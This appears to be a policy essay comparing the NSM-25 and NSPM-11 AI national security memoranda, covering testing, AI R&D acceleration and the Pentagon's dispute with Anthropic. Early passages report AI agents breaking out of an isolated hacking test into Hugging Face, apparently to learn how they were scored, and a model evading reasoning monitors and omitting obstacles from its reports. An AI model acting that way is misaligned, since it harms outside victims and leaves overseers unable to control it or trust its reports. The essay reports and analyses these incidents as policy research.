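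In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The Indian Express noted that it was one of several hacking incidents involving autonomous agents that year.

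The memorandum had asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. The incident showed that the agents could, but their motive is harder to establish. People had assigned them hacking work, and they extended it to a victim nobody had assigned. A criminal who deliberately directed such agents would not need them to have aims of their own. NTIA had called evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative risk", but that description no longer fitted after July 2026.

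Anthropic also disclosed incidents from its cybersecurity tests. By September it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low, for reasons it had discussed in an August risk report. Supervision may also be getting harder. To catch bad intentions early, developers often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

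### Whether AI is speeding up AI development

The order to test for automated AI development was the most far-sighted item on the memorandum's list. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a publicly released model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's tests included diagnosing failures in real OpenAI experiments, speeding up the training of a small language model, and improving an existing model within a fixed budget. Of these kinds of task, the AI Safety Institute had tested only the last in 2024.

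METR's study of Anthropic is a better guide to how such abilities affect the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For the study, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

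METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the company's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Researchers used the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not be twelve times as fast. If half of a project's time went on work that AI speeds up twelvefold and half on waiting for experiments to run, the project would still take 54 per cent of its former time, making it less than twice as fast.

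There are three good reasons for caution about the headline figure.

- When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of runaway progress very seriously, allows that the company may partly have been catching up with OpenAI.
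- The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.
- Outsiders cannot examine the basis of the estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing it could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

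Anthropic had reached a milder conclusion in September, when it wrote that its model's ability to accelerate its research was "in line with current trends". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought her colleagues' findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her, agrees that progress has sped up, and rejects Anthropic's November finding that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. The dispute is partly about unreleased models. METR included them and saw an acceleration, but Epoch's index covers models that outsiders can test and shows a steady trend, which is what a government relying on public releases would have seen.

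NSM-25 could have been right that AI progress would continue and still have planned for too little of it. If METR's central estimate is correct, Anthropic made one year's worth of progress at the old pace in the first year after the signing and two years' worth in the second, for a total of three. The estimate for all developers gives a total of 2.4 years' worth over the same two years. Section 1 of the memorandum does not mention the possibility that the pace might change.

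### How far events have tested the assumptions

AI has continued to become more powerful since October 2024, but this tells us almost nothing about how well the memorandum's drafters judged the odds. They wrote that AI "may continue" to become more powerful, which is consistent with both a high and a low probability. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave continued progress an 80 per cent chance in October 2024 would now score 0.04, while someone who gave it 20 per cent would score 0.64, and the drafters' wording fits both forecasts.

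The memorandum's orders were riskier. A permanent testing programme would have been largely wasted if later models had gained no new dangerous abilities, but they gained several. The choice of what to test has held up especially well, since AI companies now rate their own models on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. This is evidence that the assumption behind reading (a), that progress would continue, was true.

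It does not show that the drafters held that belief, because officials with no forecast, as in reading (c), would also have wanted the tests. The progress since then makes their caution look wise, but it does not mean they predicted that progress.

Reading (b), transformative AI by late 2029, could still be right, both as a forecast and as an account of what the drafters thought. People who expect transformative AI by then would also expect to see earlier signs such as research speed doubling at one company. But the measurements cover what models can do in tests and inside AI laboratories, and a society can be slow to change even when the tools are ready. Experts still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away, while OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

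## What the Trump administration did with the memorandum

NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, and Donald Trump was president for 501 of them. For most of that time he left the memorandum in place without visibly relying on it. When he replaced it in June 2026, he made a stronger claim for AI's importance than Biden had, but gave less reasoning about AI's future.

### In force but under review

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that had called for NSM-25. He did not revoke the memorandum itself, but in section 3 of the order he told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind.

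Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump began a separate review of everything officials had done under the 2023 order, which included NSM-25. Officials had to find measures that conflicted with Trump's policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and then suspend, revise or rescind them, or propose doing so. A department head could cancel the department's own guidance, but only the president could cancel a presidential memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association, described the order too broadly, as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI.

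Neither review ended NSM-25. A directive stays in force until a president acts on it, as the Justice Department concluded in 2000, and Trump did not act on this one until fifteen months after his adviser's recommendations were due. The delay is weak evidence of what his advisers thought of the memorandum, since they may have found much of it useful or been busy with other things. They also had little to lose by leaving it in place, because an agency that ignored one of its deadlines would answer only to the president.

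### What became of its orders

All thirty of NSM-25's dated tasks were due by the time Trump rescinded it. Nobody outside the government can tell how many the agencies finished, because the progress reports went to the president and some of the work was classified. However, the outcomes of several of the larger orders are public.

Testing of frontier models was the part of the memorandum that survived best. Biden had given the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two models before their release. Its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strictly did not count, because it had finished them before he signed the memorandum, but it published its tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, the role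 NSM-25 had given it.

But its priorities changed. In the announcement, the Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NSM-25 had also called for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models. The announcement mentioned neither, though it didn't present its list as complete. These two abilities were the items on Biden's list that depended most on what future models might do, and the word "demonstrable" suggests that the new leadership wanted to focus on dangers it could already show.

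Trump kept the policy of faster permits for data centres, but in July 2025 he revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed in his last week in office, and replaced it with his own order. NSM-25 had told agencies to help AI specialists get to the United States quickly, but in September 2025 Trump made this harder by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, the usual route for skilled foreign workers.

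In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10, the civilian rules on which the Framework was modelled, with M-25-21. For more than a year, civilian agencies therefore followed Trump's rules on AI while national security systems remained formally subject to Biden's.

It is hard to know how closely anyone followed Biden's rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published some evidence in October 2026 from a survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten told GAO that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. By February,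 the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it had authorised in the division that teaches these tenets.

The tenets date from 2021, and KJZZ noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not measure compliance with the Framework. But the Framework also required ongoing monitoring of high-impact uses. If three out of ten project officials could not tell an auditor whether monitoring would happen, the rules probably had limited influence on how the Pentagon built its systems.

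### The dispute with Anthropic

NSM-25 reflects a worry that agencies were too slow to buy and use frontier models. Its public text contains no rule for a company that sells the government a model but limits what the government may do with it.

This problem came up in February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating a contract with Anthropic. The company wanted to keep its Claude models out of lethal autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", according to Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare says essentially barred it from federal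 contracts, although many agencies went on using Claude.

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court. An appeals court had upheld it by about the start of October, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Later that month, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* mentioned that the company had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

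In Nguyen's analysis, the two sides disagreed about who controls a system once the government is using it and what the system may lawfully do. Neither issue depends on a forecast, but the dispute shows how much the models had come to matter. In October 2024, by the White House's account, agencies were still running pilots and experiments. Less than a year and a half later, the Defense Secretary considered an American supplier's restrictions on a language model serious enough to blacklist the company.

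Anthropic also disclosed that another of its products, Claude Mythos, was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Klare counts this among the developments that made the administration reconsider its hands-off approach. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that authorised the National Security Agency to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The agency would also set up a way for developers to submit such models voluntarily for review before release. Three days later, Trump replaced NSM-25.

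### The reasons for replacing it

In section 3(f) of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not list this guidance, but the Framework is the obvious example, since NSM-25 required it and the White House published the two together.

Trump's reasons, given in section 1, were that "previous administrations" had imposed "undue bureaucracy", made agencies dangerously dependent on single vendors, and made it hard for troops to adopt the most advanced technologies. In a fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House directed these complaints at NSM-25 by name, calling it "outdated" and accusing it of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

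The text of NSM-25 supports some of this. The memorandum was outdated. Some of its definitions referred to an order that Trump had revoked in January 2025, it assigned duties to an institute that had since changed its name, and its last deadline had passed in April 2026.

The complaint about bureaucracy also has a basis, since the Framework required minimum practices, inventories and waiver reports. Whether these were "undue" depends on how many problems they prevented and how much useful work they delayed. Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet names a project that the rules delayed. Biden's officials had claimed that clear rules would speed up adoption, but they gave no evidence from particular projects either.

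The claim that NSM-25 made it harder to adopt advanced AI is weaker. Adoption was slow, as Ben Buchanan later confirmed, but NSM-25 made the same complaint and ordered agencies to fix the problem. The memorandum was only 88 days old when Biden left office, and the delays before October 2024 had other causes.

The memorandum does not support the charge about single vendors. It favours no company, and it calls for simpler procurement partly so that firms new to government work can compete. Jack Corrigan made a better-founded criticism in 2024 when he argued that the drafters had sided with the small group of companies able to build the largest models, but depending on a few suppliers is different from depending on one. The White House presumably meant Anthropic, and the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic would have come from its own purchasing decisions.

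Even that dependence may have been modest. In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it hadn't been hard to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. But he was defending the decision, and stopping may have become easier after May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

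The charge of "ideological mandates" is the hardest to check because the fact sheet does not specify the mandates. The most likely candidates are the duties in NSM-25 and the Framework to protect civil rights and guard against discrimination. People will disagree about whether those are ideological. NSPM-11 itself bans AI that embeds "ideological bias". In October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers contract language to enforce a related order from 2025. The rules for that order require language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", The Vanguard USA reported.

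### The four pillars

Section 2 of NSPM-11 sets out the policy under four headings, which it calls pillars.

**Adoption** means finding missions where AI would help and removing unnecessary obstacles to using it. Agencies must make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to their staff "without delay". A related order in section 4 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own workers.

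**Adaptation** means fitting commercial or open-source AI to government work, using many suppliers of different sizes. If no commercial product is suitable, an agency may have one customised or build its own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible.

**Assurance** covers whether the AI works and who controls it. Systems must be reliable (perform as required without failing), robust (keep performing in conditions they were not designed for), steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor the system and correct it when necessary.

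This pillar also contains the administration's response to Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Army uses a company's model to plan fuel deliveries, for example, the policy is meant to prevent the company from withdrawing it during an argument over terms. But the company might also discover that a certain kind of message makes the model reveal secret routes. If the repair counts as a material modification, the company has to wait for approval before making it. NSPM-11 leaves such cases to contracts.

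It is also unclear how the policy treats refusals that a developer has trained into a model. A model trained not to choose targets would keep refusing even if the developer had no way to disable it and never changed it again, so the Army still could not use it for that purpose.

Under **Accountability**, NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Unlike the Framework, NSPM-11 does not list prohibited and high-impact uses. It requires the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue within 90 days a separate policy on the government's use of AI in national security systems.

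Section 3(b) contains the main penalty for companies. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. This also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in an alert published on Mondaq as *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, read this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is a natural reading after the dispute with Anthropic, though section 2 refers to a company's power to disable or change a system and does not mention terms of use.

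Having several vendors makes that threat easier to carry out. If each supplier had a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of falling out with the Pentagon in a given year, an agency with one supplier would have a 10 per cent chance of losing all its AI. With three suppliers and unrelated disputes, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But the disputes may well be related, because several companies might object to the same use of their models, such as in autonomous weapons. Three suppliers would then give much less protection.

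### The two memoranda compared

The table compares the public texts on the points that bear most directly on what their drafters assumed about AI.

| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance | "An era-defining technology" | "Among the most transformative technologies to national security" in US history |
| Trajectory | Four drivers of progress "show little sign of abating", so AI "may continue" to become more powerful | No drivers and no forecast; a mention of "rapidly evolving capabilities" |
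| Frontier AI | A general-purpose model near the cutting edge of performance | Used but not defined |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour and automated AI development; classified tests as well | None listed; tests of whether the government's own AI works and is secure |
| Review | Periodic review of the Framework; yearly review of departments' guidance; yearly progress reports until at least 2030 | Yearly review of the autonomous weapons directive and of agencies' guidance |

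NSPM-11 contains the bolder claim about AI's importance, but the claim is a prediction and is limited to national security. Trump wrote that AI "will be" among the most transformative technologies in that field, while Biden wrote that AI "has emerged" as an era-defining technology. AI could transform national security, as radar did, without being transformative AI in the wider sense.

NSPM-11 also fails the test that NSM-25 failed. It gives no date for any capability, no description of AI that could do most human work, and no tasking that would make sense only if such AI were close. It orders a roadmap for secure computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", but this assumes only continued progress, as in reading (a).

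The goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" rests on the same assumption, since a lead in developing models lasts only while the models keep improving. In November 2026, Emil Michael put China six months to a year behind the United States, according to Hindustan Times. Paul Scharre had assumed a gap of 18 to 24 months in 2024. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if the lead has shrunk, the United States has more reason to concentrate on adoption, as NSPM-11 does.

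Most of NSPM-11's orders would be worth carrying out even if AI had stopped improving in June 2026. Agencies that lacked the models the public was already using would still need faster procurement. Staff would still need the new training curriculum, and the government would still want suppliers who could not switch off its systems. NSPM-11 therefore depends less on continued AI progress than NSM-25 did, since Biden's permanent testing programme was worth much more if new models kept gaining dangerous abilities.

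All eleven of NSPM-11's dated tasks were due within 120 days, while only nine of NSM-25's thirty were due that soon, and its longest deadline was almost eighteen months. Trump's stated reason for the hurry was that agencies had wasted years, though short deadlines could also reflect a belief that decisive advances were coming.

The missing definition of frontier AI matters little in practice, because NSM-25's definition moved with the best models of the day, and an agency told to get "the most advanced frontier models" can work out roughly which ones they are. The missing passage on what drives progress is more interesting, because the argument for continued progress had become stronger. In 2024 the drafters had to explain to sceptical departments why general-purpose models deserved attention. By June 2026 the leading models had improved so much that Trump's drafters may have thought the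 point no longer needed arguing. The omission is therefore poor evidence that they expected less of AI than their predecessors had.

NSPM-11 goes further than NSM-25 by including steerability and controllability, which cover systems that resist correction or pursue a goal nobody gave them. Neither problem was among the nine risks that NSM-25 listed for the government's own AI. The terms may be meant for more independent systems, such as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, since an office that labels satellite images has little reason to worry about its software's objectives. They may instead be meant to address control by vendors, because a commander cannot rely on a system that its maker can steer from outside.

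Another definition seems to reflect an older idea of how AI goes wrong. "AI incident response" means dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaks, including those caused by malfunctions and attacks. The phrase appears nowhere else in the public text, so it may be used in the classified annex or left over from an earlier draft. The definition would not easily cover the best-known AI incident of the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test five weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, because the agents' performance had not degraded and OpenAI had not lost its data.

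### Continuity, caution or lost safeguards

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He thought its emphasis on human responsibility was consistent with Biden's memorandum and with what experts from both parties had argued for years, but he had doubts about whether the Trump White House would follow its own rules.

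The texts largely support him. Both presidents told agencies to adopt commercial frontier models faster, hire specialists, simplify purchasing and build secure computing facilities. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, noted that the new directive also tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, which was a main concern in NSM-25. NSPM-11 adds a newer threat, malicious distillation, which means copying a model using its answers.

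Klare saw NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution. He contrasted its required testing and ban on unlawful surveillance with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House described a race with rivals and called for fewer regulations. NSPM-11 moved Trump's policy part of the way back to Biden's, but it is not more cautious than NSM-25 and the Framework, which already required testing in realistic conditions.

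The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objected that Trump had removed the Framework's prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices without replacing them with anything comparable. It also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

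EPIC read the text correctly. The rescission took effect on 5 June, and the replacement policy was not due until 3 September, so agencies had no presidential list of prohibited uses for up to three months. Other laws and policies still applied, and some of the Framework's prohibitions, including the one on nuclear decisions, repeated earlier Pentagon rules. EPIC did not mention the replacement policy, which had to be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules in M-25-21. Those rules also single out high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore much of what EPIC objected to losing.

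Changes at the Department of Homeland Security give some support to its concern. The department revised its AI directive in September 2026, and the new version covers its national security systems. The department's chief AI officer can now waive prohibitions on AI uses, which the Framework never allowed, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive keeps some firm bans, such as one on arresting or searching people based on AI output alone, but that ban can now be waived too.

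Nguyen instead contrasted Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body for testing with a new approach that brings testing "in-house". This overstates the change, because agencies under NSM-25 already had to test the AI they planned to use. NSPM-11 strengthens those tests with standard methods and a dedicated test range, but contains little on testing companies' models for dangerous abilities.

The order of 2 June partly fills that gap. It gives the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a leading part in reviewing new models before their release, a job Biden had assigned mostly to civilians. Klare says the aim is to find and repair flaws in time, and the order also sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to work together on software vulnerabilities. The order therefore mainly addresses cyberattacks, the ability on Biden's list in which models had improved most visibly.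 Officials were responding to an ability that a company had already demonstrated, whereas Jake Sullivan had wanted the government to be ready before that point.

### After the deadlines

Four items were due on 3 September 2026: a revised directive on autonomous weapons, the policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and the roadmap for computing facilities. Another seven were due on 3 October, including new procurement processes, a training curriculum and a reserve of outside AI experts. Small Wars Journal (2026) also listed terminating contracts among the tasks due on 3 September, but the memorandum sets no deadline for it.

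Several of these may exist without the public knowing. An annex is meant to be secret, and agencies can change their procurement processes without announcing it. The Committee on National Security Systems also had other work. In another memorandum that June, Trump gave it 30 days to revise its own procedures, 60 to issue a policy roadmap and 90 to harmonise its existing policies, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

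A revised weapons directive should be easier to spot, because the Pentagon published earlier versions. Apparently none had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The revision was bound to be difficult, because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

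Military planners stated a more explicit assumption about AI than either president had. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine gives no date for this and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and in November Michael described the military as still quite conservative in its use of AI in war.

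Hegseth has committed more to cheap drones than to frontier models' possible future abilities. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that creating it requires approval from Congress. A new command is expensive and slow to set up, but Hegseth did not need to expect transformative AI to justify one, because the war in Ukraine had already shown what drones could do. Michael admitted that the United States had been "caught flat-footed" by drone warfare because "we just didn't imagine it". His admission supports critics' complaint in 2024 that NSM-25 concentrated on frontier models and left out the smaller ones that guide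 drones.

Congress has asked for the forecast that both presidents left out. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must analyse where the technology is heading, including possible routes to AGI, and propose policies for systems more advanced than any that existed when the act passed. LawAI, a legal research institute, worried that the committee might lose momentum among the Pentagon's many priorities. It was somewhat encouraged by a letter Senator Jim Banks sent to Hegseth in March 2026, asking for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.
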